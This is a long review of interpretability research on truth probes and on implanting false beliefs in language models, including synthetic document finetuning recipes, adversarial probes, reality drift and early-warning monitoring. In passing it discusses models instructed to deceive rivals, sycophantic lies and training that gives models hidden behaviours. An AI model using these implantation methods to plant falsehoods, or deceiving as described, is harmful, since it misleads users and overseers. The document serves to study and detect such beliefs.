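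A faulty probe can still do well on ordinary test cases. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals on Llama 3.1 8B, and compared a probe retrained for each variant with a single probe trained on a reference instruction. For one variant, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but in conversations with rivals the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. Someone who had only the retrained probe might have concluded that this instruction changed how the model represents the truth. Both probes were tested on the same activations, so the disagreement must have come from the probes.

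In misinformation research, the expected answer is usually the accepted one. A developer may have trained a model to deny a myth that it absorbed in pretraining. A probe trained on ordinary facts, where the true answer is also the expected one, could then score the myth as false because the model is supposed to deny it. The probe would miss a belief rather than raise a false alarm. Jayabahu's remedy is to include training cases where the true and expected answers differ, but this requires examples whose answers are already known. For hidden beliefs, the researcher would need claims that the model is already known to believe but deny, which are the cases the probe is supposed to find.

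### Claims that are neither true nor false

Most probes must place every statement somewhere between true and false, although the model may have no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, including claims with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Even after they modified three common kinds of probe so that these did not have to label a statement true or false, the probes still often gave the invented claims one of those labels with high confidence. In a search for misinformation, an obscure claim that the model has never encountered could therefore look like a belief.

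Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe with separate directions for true, false and neither. It examines every token of a statement, because the last one may not carry the relevant information, and it can return more than one label when the evidence is unclear. It identified the three classes better than the common probes, including on subjects it had not seen in training. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth does not necessarily mean that the model represents a claim as false. However, the statements labelled neither use invented names, which may differ from real obscure facts in ways a probe can recognise.

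In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much the same kind of probe's classifications depend on how researchers label invented claims. They first trained the probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they retrained it with the invented claims labeled as true and checked which actually true statements it no longer classified as true. They repeated this with claims from well-known fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

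| Statements | Lost the label "true" when invented claims counted as true | Lost it when fictional claims counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medical uses | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Word meanings | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The percentages are shares of all the true statements in each test set. For word meanings, the 32.7 per cent is nearly half of the true statements that the original probe had labelled as true. The model and its activations stayed the same while the probe's training labels for other statements changed, so the difference in the probe's output cannot reflect a change in what the model believed.

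The size of the effect depends partly on how many claims were relabelled. The set of word meanings contained about 3,500 invented claims and fewer than 2,500 true ones, so counting the invented claims as true more than doubled that class. But counting the set's almost 2,450 fictional claims as true had a much smaller effect. Dies and colleagues explain the difference by familiarity. In the models' activations, invented claims lie close to ordinary factual statements, while fictional claims form a more distinct group.

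They also ran a behavioural version, placing 100 invented claims before each question as things to treat as true. The model then stopped endorsing between 21 and 36 per cent of the true statements, compared with 18 to 26 per cent when the claims came from fiction. But the subjects fell in the opposite order than in the probe test, with cities now the least stable. Familiarity therefore seems to matter in both tests, but instability in a probe does not reliably predict which subjects will be unstable in the answers. To check a suspect claim, a researcher can retrain the probe under several reasonable treatments of unknown statements and keep the flag only if it appears under all of them.

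### General and specific truth directions

Some probes work very well on new subjects, while others fail on small changes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both results are correct because some of a model's truth directions work for nearly every kind of statement, some for several related kinds, and some for only one. A probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of these directions, and how well it works on other subjects depends on that mixture.

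The researchers tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but they could barely detect sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To elicit these lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again on behalf of a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie.

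A probe trained on all the types together, including sycophantic lies, performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues also removed the shared directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still worked on their own type of statement but were close to chance on the others. Both general and specific directions therefore seem to exist, and a probe's failure on other types of statement does not prove that a model lacks a general representation of truth.

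Ying and colleagues took the model's first answer as its true belief, but the expert's opinion may have changed that belief, which would also explain the near-chance result. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiments suggest that this happens when models defer. If the model had come to accept the expert's answer, it was not lying, and the probe was right not to detect a lie. The success of the jointly trained probe does not settle whether the first probe was faulty, because the jointly trained probe may have learned to recognise deference as well as falsehood.

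Comparing pretrained and assistant-trained versions of the models gives some support to the view that the encoding changed. In the pretrained versions of Llama's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the assistant-trained versions, this fell to 0.59 and 0.62. Ying and colleagues conclude that assistant training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in activation space. A probe that works on a pretrained model may therefore need retesting after every later stage of training.

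Ying and colleagues found a way to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of statement will work on another. They compared the directions of probes trained on each kind, giving more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary a lot. This similarity accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for an ordinary measure of the angle between them. But the calculation also requires a trained probe for the new kind of statement, and nobody has a labelled collection of naturally acquired hidden beliefs from which to train one.

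### Reading information and using it

Even a probe that generalizes perfectly shows only that the activations contain some information, which later layers may not use. A model given the sentence "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" must retain something about the word "cube", and a probe could detect that word whether or not the model uses the law in a calculation. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did.

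Ying and colleagues adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Adjusting along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5 per cent more likely relative to the wrong one. Adjusting along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7 per cent less likely relative to the wrong one.

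These effects are small, and they rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model does not use as a unit. They also note that the questions tested only factual knowledge, while the general direction included information about sycophancy. The sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. The result therefore raises doubts about whether models use a general truth direction, but doesn't rule it out.

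Jayabahu's game more sharply separates how well a probe reads the truth from whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. In the model that always deceived rivals, pushing the activations along the direction from the probe with the perfect AUROC made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model that was only instructed to deceive, pushing along the better probe's direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers only between 37 and 52 per cent when the secret value was 1. The direction from the probe trained only on allies, which was much worse at reading the truth, moved it between 16 and 93 per cent. However, since each push was the same in every trial, it may have favoured one answer whatever the secret value was.

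Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad guarded against a related mistake by also measuring the effect on an irrelevant word. They took a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in", pushed the activation in both directions, and recorded the log-probabilities of "Latvia" and of a random word of the same length. If, to use invented numbers, reversing the push changed the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.8 and that of the random word by 0.5, only the difference of 0.3 would be specific to the correct answer. On a standardised scale, this difference averaged 0.44 for their own probe's direction and 0.16 for a difference-of-means direction. The method from *Truth is Universal* reached 0.41, though it was less accurate than their probe at classifying statements.

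A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Zolfaghari pushed activations along the honesty direction and found no consistent effect on the answers, but the stronger pushes often made the models repeat the same few words. A push can also be too weak, or the model may hold the same information in layers the researcher didn't change. For inverse cube gravity, a researcher could find a truth direction using unrelated facts, push the activations for the cube law towards "false", and give the model a physics problem. The most convincing result would be for its answer to change from a twenty-seventh to a ninth while its other calculations stayed the same, which would make it hard to dismiss the original flag as a probe error.

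## Do models trained on a false claim come to believe it?

Nobody has a full list of the falsehoods that a model absorbed in pretraining, so when a probe flags one, researchers often can't check whether the model believes it. To avoid this problem, they can deliberately train a model on documents that assert a false claim. They then know which claim to test, and they can compare the retrained model with the original, which was not trained on those documents.

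Knowing what a model was trained on isn't enough to know what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model has come to believe a claim it was trained on takes essentially the same methods as checking for any other belief. It adds that the model may hold the claim only in some contexts or as part of a role. For example, Tian and Rizoiu's models nearly always preferred the false capitals in direct tests but rarely chose them in the card game.

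An experimenter therefore needs several tests that can fail for different reasons. Slocum and colleagues used a broad set to measure belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. If a belief is deep, the model uses it in related tasks and keeps it when challenged, and its activations for the claim resemble those for known truths. They tested 24 false claims, grouped by how hard they expected each to be to implant. In most experiments, they implanted one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B.

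| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Dated after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Dated before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
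| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Their running example is the claim that the standard oven temperature for cakes is 450°F (232°C), when it is really about 350°F (177°C).

### Three ways to implant a claim

Synthetic document finetuning begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. For example, the description can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length under the inverse cube law, which a statement of the law alone would leave open.

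A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them, and criticises and revises each one. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, and costs roughly $80 per claim with the model the researchers mostly used.

Before training, the researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then train the finished chat assistant to predict all this text except the marker, as in pretraining. The assistant learns to write about very hot ovens after the marker and is less likely to bring them up elsewhere.

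The second method, prompting, gives the model instructions that argue for the false claim, without changing its weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of these instructions, making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers used the most effective set.

The third method edits the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which treats part of the model as a lookup table. The key is the activation for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, and the value is the answer, 350°F. AlphaEdit changes the weights so that the same key retrieves 450°F. This suits a simple swap, but a detailed story has to be split into single sentences, many of which make poor keys. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding that it was the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment mixes the extra words into the key. Making many more edits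 for each sentence did not reliably help.

### Does the model use the claim?

The first group of tests measures generality. In the downstream tasks, the model does a job in which the claim matters but isn't the subject, such as writing code for a smart oven. In questions about causal implications, the model has to work out a consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. Fermi estimates are rough calculations in several steps, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

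Prompting and synthetic document finetuning led the model to use the false claims in all three kinds of test, although less so in the downstream tasks when the claim was egregious. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief. The finetuned models expressed the false claims as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, the language of all the training documents.

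One published transcript shows why these results need careful reading. The implanted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked the finetuned model to improve a trading program, it built the program around this idea. A model without the false belief might also have suggested Fibonacci levels, because they are a familiar idea in trading and the request had already mentioned that traders seemed to cluster around certain percentage levels. The model's citation of 2018 research by a Dr Elena Marconi, who exists only in the invented world, is better evidence of the belief.

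The scores for events after the training data ends should also be compared with the original model's scores. Even the original model often favoured the false version of these events. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which nothing happened, was more plausible. The original model also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about these events, while the finetuned model declined a fifth, and each model's score covers only the questions it answered. A high score for these events is therefore weaker evidence of the training's effect than the same score for Roman concrete.

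How widely a model uses a claim depends on the variety of the training documents. One experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many writing prompts were used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety had little effect on answers to direct questions, but models trained on varied documents did much better on the tests of generality. Two models could therefore give the same answer about cake temperatures, while only one might use it when planning a bakery. If misinformation from the web behaves similarly, a myth that appears in recipes, news reports and arguments should produce a deeper belief than one that people copy and paste unchanged.

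Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to act on implanted claims. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, where researchers use the method to test how models behave. The models often recalled an implanted fact when questioned directly but showed no sign of it in their reasoning or actions during a task. For example, a model might be trained on documents stating that European regulators prefer defensive programming, yet ignore this when rewriting a piece of software. Documents about rewriting that kind of software worked better. Putting the test's prompts at the start of the training documents worked best, but it made some models much worse chat assistants.

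These models state the claim but do not act on it, which is the reverse of a hidden belief. Researchers who rely on direct questions can therefore overestimate a belief as well as miss one. The remedies also weaken the evidence from later tests, because a model trained on documents that begin with the test prompt may have learned only to mention the claim after that prompt, without forming a belief it would apply to an unfamiliar task.

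### Does the claim survive a challenge?

A model might use a claim in many tasks and still abandon it as soon as someone questions it. Slocum and colleagues first asked an open-ended question about each claim, then added challenges. In one, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the falsehood in a text that supported the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from it.

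Telling the finetuned models to answer from first principles only slightly reduced their agreement with the implanted claims. In the debates, they mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented world. Their belief in egregious claims was less robust, as in the gravity case. Prompted models, by contrast, often returned to the truth under pressure, although they had applied the false claims widely in the earlier tests. The researchers conclude that prompting had not changed these models' underlying beliefs.

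That conclusion seems right if "underneath" means in the weights, which prompting does not change. But a prompted model may still have accepted the claim for part of the conversation, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found when models deferred to a source. A prompted model also has the source of the claim in its context and can disregard it. A finetuned model has no such text to reject, which may be one reason its belief lasts longer.

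The researchers tested whether longer reasoning would lead a model to correct itself by implanting six false claims into Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before answering. They asked it to reason in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to imagine having anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also cut off or extended its reasoning to an exact length. None of these methods consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one answer, Qwen mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. It rarely changed its position, and when it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

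The longest reasoning in this experiment was about 1,200 tokens, after which the model only repeated itself. Many current models can reason productively for much longer. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training had not taught models to question their own beliefs, so a model trained to do so might behave differently. In several model families, with sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as much as smaller ones.

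Sutradhar and Roger found similar resistance in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They finetuned 25 copies of it, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. One claim was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Some test questions were based on the true fact instead, such as one about ferry routes around New York that mentioned its location on the Atlantic coast. A model had to contradict the question to maintain the false claim. The finetuned copies did this more often than the original model with the claim in its prompt, and more often than a model trained to accept any claim in its prompt.

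### What an ordinary truth probe reads

A model might behave in all these ways because it has learned to act as if it believed the claim, so Slocum and colleagues also examined activations. After implanting a claim, they trained a logistic regression probe on layer 35 of the altered Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. They checked that the probe worked on other sets of simple statements, then applied it to the implanted claim.

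For this test, they turned a multiple-choice question into two statements. One might give 450°F, the false claim, as the standard temperature for cakes, and the other 350°F. They counted an implanted belief only if the probe classified the first as true and the second as false. A probe that classified each statement independently at random would meet this condition only a quarter of the time.

In finetuned models, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues explain that if the probe correctly labels the implanted claim as false, the model may still represent the truth even though it answers otherwise, while a probe that mistakenly labels the claim as true suggests a real change of belief.

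But the probe gave the same kind of reading for prompted models, whose apparent beliefs collapsed when challenged. It evidently cannot distinguish a belief stored in the weights from a claim the model has accepted only for one conversation. Anyone using a probe to look for misinformation should therefore test the claim with as little other text in the prompt as possible, because a false article in the prompt could produce the same reading as a false belief from training.

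Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a probe trained on true and false statements. It translates activations from the middle layers into words that the model is inclined to write, whether or not it writes them. They counted how often the lens produced words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared much more often when the original Qwen3-8B processed a false claim than when its prompt contained no claim. In a copy finetuned on one false claim, they stayed rare for that claim but still appeared for other false claims.

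This contrast indicates that finetuning did not suppress words of doubt in general. When a model rejected a claim, the researchers measured its activations on supportive text written by another model, which complicates the comparison, but they found similar results when the models read only the prompt. Still, the absence of doubt is weaker evidence of belief than use of the claim.

### A probe trained to catch implanted falsehoods

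The ordinary probe is trained only on general knowledge, so it can detect whether an implanted claim looks more like a familiar truth than a familiar falsehood, but it would miss any other difference between implanted claims and real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues designed a second, adversarial probe to search for such a difference.

They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that made the experiment cheaper, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. Each of the 60 facts had its own set of statements, called a domain. They trained a probe on the layer 15 activations for 59 domains, labelling each statement by whether it was really true, then tested it on the remaining domain, and repeated this for each domain. When cakes were the test, for instance, the probe would have learned from the other 19 implanted falsehoods, labelled as false,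 but would have seen nothing about cakes.

An example with invented activations shows how the two probes can disagree. The first number in each activation represents whatever separates ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods, and the second represents some feature that training gave the implanted falsehoods. Both probes use the difference of means. The ordinary probe is trained on only the first two rows, while the adversarial one is trained on all three, with the last two labeled false.

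| Statement | Activation | Score from the ordinary probe | Score from the adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, −2) | 2 | −1 |

The ordinary probe's direction is (2, 0), which ignores the second number, so the probe gives the implanted falsehood the same score as a truth. The adversarial probe's average false statement is (0, −1), so its direction is (1, 1) and the implanted falsehood gets a negative score. If another implanted falsehood had the activation (1, 0), with no mark, both probes would classify it as true because nothing in its activation would distinguish it from an ordinary truth.

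The adversarial probe detected most of the falsehoods implanted by finetuning, but it missed all of those dated after the model's training data ends and three of the five dated before. Unlike the ordinary probe, it also detected claims that the researchers supplied by prompting. For the more plausible claims, finetuning therefore produced something closer to real knowledge than a persuasive prompt did.

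Slocum and colleagues point out that catching a claim in this way does not show that the model disbelieves it. In the example, the second number might represent doubt, but it might equally reflect the style of the training documents. The researchers included the 20 implanted truths to reduce this risk. The probe had to classify them as true, so it could not succeed just by detecting which facts had been implanted. When the researchers removed these truths from the probe's training set, it caught more of the falsehoods dated before the end of the training data, but still missed some of them and all of the later ones.

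The researchers also tried to find out what the adversarial probe had detected. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. The probe relied on features for truth and falsehood, for hypothetical situations, and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have been responding to that difference, which would be little evidence about belief. The features for hypotheticals are more suggestive, because a model might store an implanted claim partly as a supposition, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does.

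### Why plausible falsehoods are hardest to detect

Whether a model comes to believe a false claim it is trained on depends strongly on how plausible it finds the claim beforehand. Slocum and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions before finetuning and measured the probability it assigned to the false answers. In most of their tests, these probabilities accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between the 24 claims in how strongly the model later believed them. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted later belief much less well. A model's probabilities can therefore give some indication of which false claims it would come to believe after further training.

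The apparent quality of the source mattered much less. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. When asked, Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet it still learned from them. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. The least plausible claims needed more documents, though belief typically appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

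Plausible claims are thus easier to implant and harder for an adversarial probe to separate from the truth. Together, these results limit what activations can reveal. If a model has fully accepted that Indonesia withdrew its application to BRICS, an accurate truth probe should label the claim as true, just as it labels the claim that Paris is in France. A tester would have to check the claim against outside evidence to learn that the model's belief is wrong.

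This limit matters less to a researcher with a list of known myths, who can run an ordinary probe on them and look for any that it labels as true. Deeply believed myths should be the easiest to find this way, but they will be the hardest to find when the aim is to discover which of a model's beliefs are false without consulting outside sources. Even a perfect adversarial probe would help only partly, because it needs labelled falsehoods that entered the model in much the same way as the ones being sought, and getting a good collection of those from pretraining is much of the problem.

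The evidence for this limit is fairly narrow. The adversarial test used linear probes on one layer of one small model, with only five plausible claims dated before the model's training cutoff. A nonlinear probe, or a probe on another layer, might separate claims that these probes could not. The test still shows that a probe can perform well on ordinary facts, learn from many known examples of implanted falsehoods, and miss other implanted falsehoods.

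### Effects on the model's other beliefs

Training a model on thousands of documents about one claim can have side effects, the simplest of which is that the model mentions the subject too often. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, was approved. The model might then mention Relyvrio when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. The marker and the ordinary web pages in the standard recipe greatly reduced these off-topic mentions but did not eliminate them. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker, and in some experiments the web pages too, because they wanted the model to bring the implanted facts into its work.

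An implanted belief may be unusually easy to find, because the model raises the subject unprompted and the retraining can leave traces in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. Someone who tests a detection method on implanted beliefs could therefore overestimate how often it would find a myth the model learned in pretraining.

A less obvious side effect is that the model gets worse at telling real things from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this "reality drift". They gave models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They made up the name Tavoxidine, which did not appear in the training documents. They also asked about real things, such as penicillin, and famous fictional ones.

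The most striking changes came in models that Nutter and colleagues had trained on documents describing a hidden behaviour, such as self-promotion. On average, these versions of Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance of being real, compared with 3 per cent before training. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1 to 55 per cent. The researchers then ran a smaller experiment with five false factual claims, which is closer to misinformation.

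They compared two ways of training on the documents. The usual way is to finetune the finished assistant directly. The other, which they call grafting, is to train the earlier pretrained model on the documents and add the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant's weights. In the table, the gap is the average probability a model gives that real things are real, minus the average probability it gives that made-up things are real. All figures are out of 100.

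| Version of Qwen3-14B | Belief in the implanted claims | Gap between real and made-up things | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Finetuned directly | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Finetuned directly, at an earlier checkpoint | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 |

The earlier checkpoint matters because direct finetuning might have caused more damage simply by implanting the claims more strongly. But at a similar level of belief, the grafted model still kept much more of the gap and nearly all of its general ability. Direct finetuning also cut a measure of how consistent the model's preferences were from 65.3 to 30.6, while the grafted model scored 60.1. Sutradhar and Roger asked Qwen3-8B the same kind of question and found that finetuning on a single claim also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones.

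The marker in Slocum and colleagues' recipe seems to prevent much of this. When Nutter and colleagues added such a marker to the documents about hidden behaviours, the average probability that a directly finetuned model assigned to made-up things being real fell from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent. The model also showed the intended behaviour less strongly. Slocum and colleagues' models, which were trained with the marker, may therefore have drifted less than the Tyrell Corporation example suggests.

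Drift can still mislead a tester, because a finetuned model that has become more likely to accept made-up things in general may accept the implanted claim partly for that reason. Testers therefore need to measure the baseline for unrelated falsehoods on both the finetuned model and the original.

Probes are affected too. Nutter and colleagues trained probes on unrelated facts and applied them to statements that various things exist. In the Qwen models with hidden behaviours, the gap between the probes' readings for real and made-up things fell from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points after direct finetuning. Most of this change came from real things becoming less credible in the probes' readings, whereas in the models' answers, made-up things had become more credible. With probes fitted to the original Qwen model, the AUROC for distinguishing real from fictional things fell from 0.84 to 0.65, though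 for Llama 3.3 70B it barely changed. A probe fitted before the training can therefore become unreliable afterwards, even on subjects that the training documents never mentioned.

Much of the damage seems to come from retraining a finished assistant rather than from learning something false. Nutter and colleagues tested this by giving a pretrained Qwen model documents about a concern for animal welfare and only then training it as an assistant. It believed that the things invented in the documents were real as firmly as a directly finetuned model did. But the average probability it gave to other made-up things being real was only 5 percentage points higher than that of a comparison model that had not seen the documents. A myth learned in ordinary pretraining is also learned before assistant training, so it may leave the model's other beliefs largely intact. A detector that relies on signs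 of wider damage would probably miss it.

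## Does misinformation change a model's internals before it changes its answers?

Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply models believed implanted claims after training had ended, so their tests can't show whether the beliefs were visible inside the models while the answers were still correct. To find out, a researcher has to test a model at a series of checkpoints as it learns a falsehood and see whether the internal measurement or the answers change first. If the internal measurement changes first, a developer updating a model with new web pages could stop the training and remove the misleading pages before any user received a false answer.

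### What would count as an early warning

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) defines terms for predicting when a model will acquire an ability during training, which apply equally well to false beliefs. The event is the first checkpoint at which the model's behaviour meets a fixed criterion. A forecaster sees only the measurements made so far and may raise one alarm. The lead is the time from the alarm to the event, and an alarm after the event scores zero. Researchers set the alarm's threshold using separate training runs, so that the alarm goes off in at most 5 per cent of runs in which the event never happens.

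For a false belief, the event could be the first checkpoint at which a model prefers the false answer under most of several wordings. If the alarm goes off at step 400 of training and the answers change at step 900, the lead is 500 steps. To measure false alarms, the researcher also needs runs that should not produce the belief, such as runs of the same length on documents that state the truth. The false-alarm rate should be calculated per run, because a threshold with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint would produce at least one false alarm in 64 per cent of runs with 20 checkpoints, if the errors were independent.

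A high AUROC does not show that a detector gives early warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, demonstrated this with a different failure, in which a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches its token limit. On one model, they compared four monitors with almost perfect AUROCs. One only checked whether the response had reached the limit, so it could not warn of the failure in advance. In the last 256 tokens before the repetition began, the best of the other three flagged more than three times as many tokens as either of the remaining two.

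De Negri and colleagues also compared their monitors with random alarms. This comparison matters because even a random alarm will probably come before a late event. If a model's answers change at step 900 of 1,000, about nine in ten alarms placed at random would come before the change. Their probes did better than random alarms, and on two of the three models the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition. On the third, it came after the repetition had begun. Activations can therefore give early warning of some failures within a single response, but this result doesn't show whether they do so for false beliefs during training.

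### The log-likelihood difference

A common way to follow a belief across checkpoints is to compare the probabilities of a true and a false answer to the same question. The log-likelihood difference is

D = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

where the logarithms are natural. D is positive when the true answer is more probable, zero when the two are equally probable, and negative when the false answer is more probable. Suppose a model's probabilities for the capital of France change as follows during training on false text:

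| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Marseille | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| All other answers | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| D | 2.48 | 0.22 |

Paris is still the most probable answer, so a tester who checked only the top answer would see no change. An alarm that goes off when D falls below 1 would detect the change.

However, D is calculated from the model's output probabilities, not its activations, so it still measures behaviour. A tester who sampled 20 answers at each checkpoint would also notice the change, because Marseille would appear about eight times instead of once. An activation reading would show that the internals change first only if it crossed its threshold before D did.

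D can also fall without the model becoming much less confident of the truth. In the example, the lower probability of Paris accounts for only 0.18 of the 2.26 fall in D. The other 2.08 comes from the higher probability of Marseille, which gained mostly from other wrong answers.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. If the error can take ten forms and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. D is then 2.30, although the model doesn't favour correct solutions over errors as a whole. Krestnikov instead calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and every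 possible wrong solution. For the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, that share was 59 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when the only error included was the one that had appeared in training.

Answer length also affects the comparison, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower ones. When Krestnikov's errors followed a single consistent rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, a slight apparent preference for the errors. The wrong solutions were shorter on average, however, and the share rose to between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Length is less of a problem when following one pair of answers over time, since their lengths don't change, but it matters more when a researcher treats D = 0 as the point at which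 the model starts to believe the falsehood.

### An experiment with repeated falsehoods

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used the log-likelihood difference to follow false beliefs as they formed during continual pretraining, in which a developer updates an existing model by training it on new text. They studied four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

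The researchers paired well-known facts with plausible false alternatives, such as the tiger, not the cheetah, being the fastest animal. They wrote each version into passages in the style of social media, encyclopaedias, news reports, forums and academic papers. Of the 212 items in the collection, they used 52 for training, which lasted about 12,000 steps. The false version made up 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the training text, depending on the run. They classified the models' answers as correct, false or ambiguous.

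| Share of training text that was false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and up to about 64% in the largest model |

Another 25 to 35 per cent of answers were typically ambiguous, whatever the share of false text. Churina and colleagues conclude that the training replaced true beliefs with false ones instead of making the models uncertain.

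The results also fit a simpler description, in which the models roughly reproduced the proportions in their training text. In the run described in detail, with 10 per cent false text, 64 per cent of the answers were correct and 8 per cent were false, so 11 per cent of the unambiguous answers were false, close to the share of false text. With 50 per cent false text, about 40 per cent of the unambiguous answers were false. A model that learns how often people make each claim would behave in a similar way.

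#### How abrupt the changes were

Churina and colleagues report that models often kept the same preference for a long time and then switched quickly. When the training text was entirely false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, or at most about a million tokens. They suggest a false association stays latent until the model has seen it often enough, then takes over rapidly. If so, an internal measurement could detect the falsehood before the answers changed.

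Abrupt switches are weak evidence for such a period because the classification itself can create them. An answer pair counts as correct when D is above zero and as false when it is below. If D falls steadily from 2.5 to −0.5, the classification stays the same for most of the decline and changes only when D crosses zero. In the run with 50 per cent false text, the average preference at the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter model fell to about −0.6 halfway through training and −1.5 at the end, which looks more gradual than abrupt. Individual questions may still have switched suddenly at different times, since averaging would smooth out those switches.

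The researchers recorded both the answers and D at each checkpoint, so their data might show how much earlier one changed than the other. They recommend monitoring internal representations to catch false beliefs before they cause wrong answers, but they report no lead time for any measurement.

#### How far the results apply to real training

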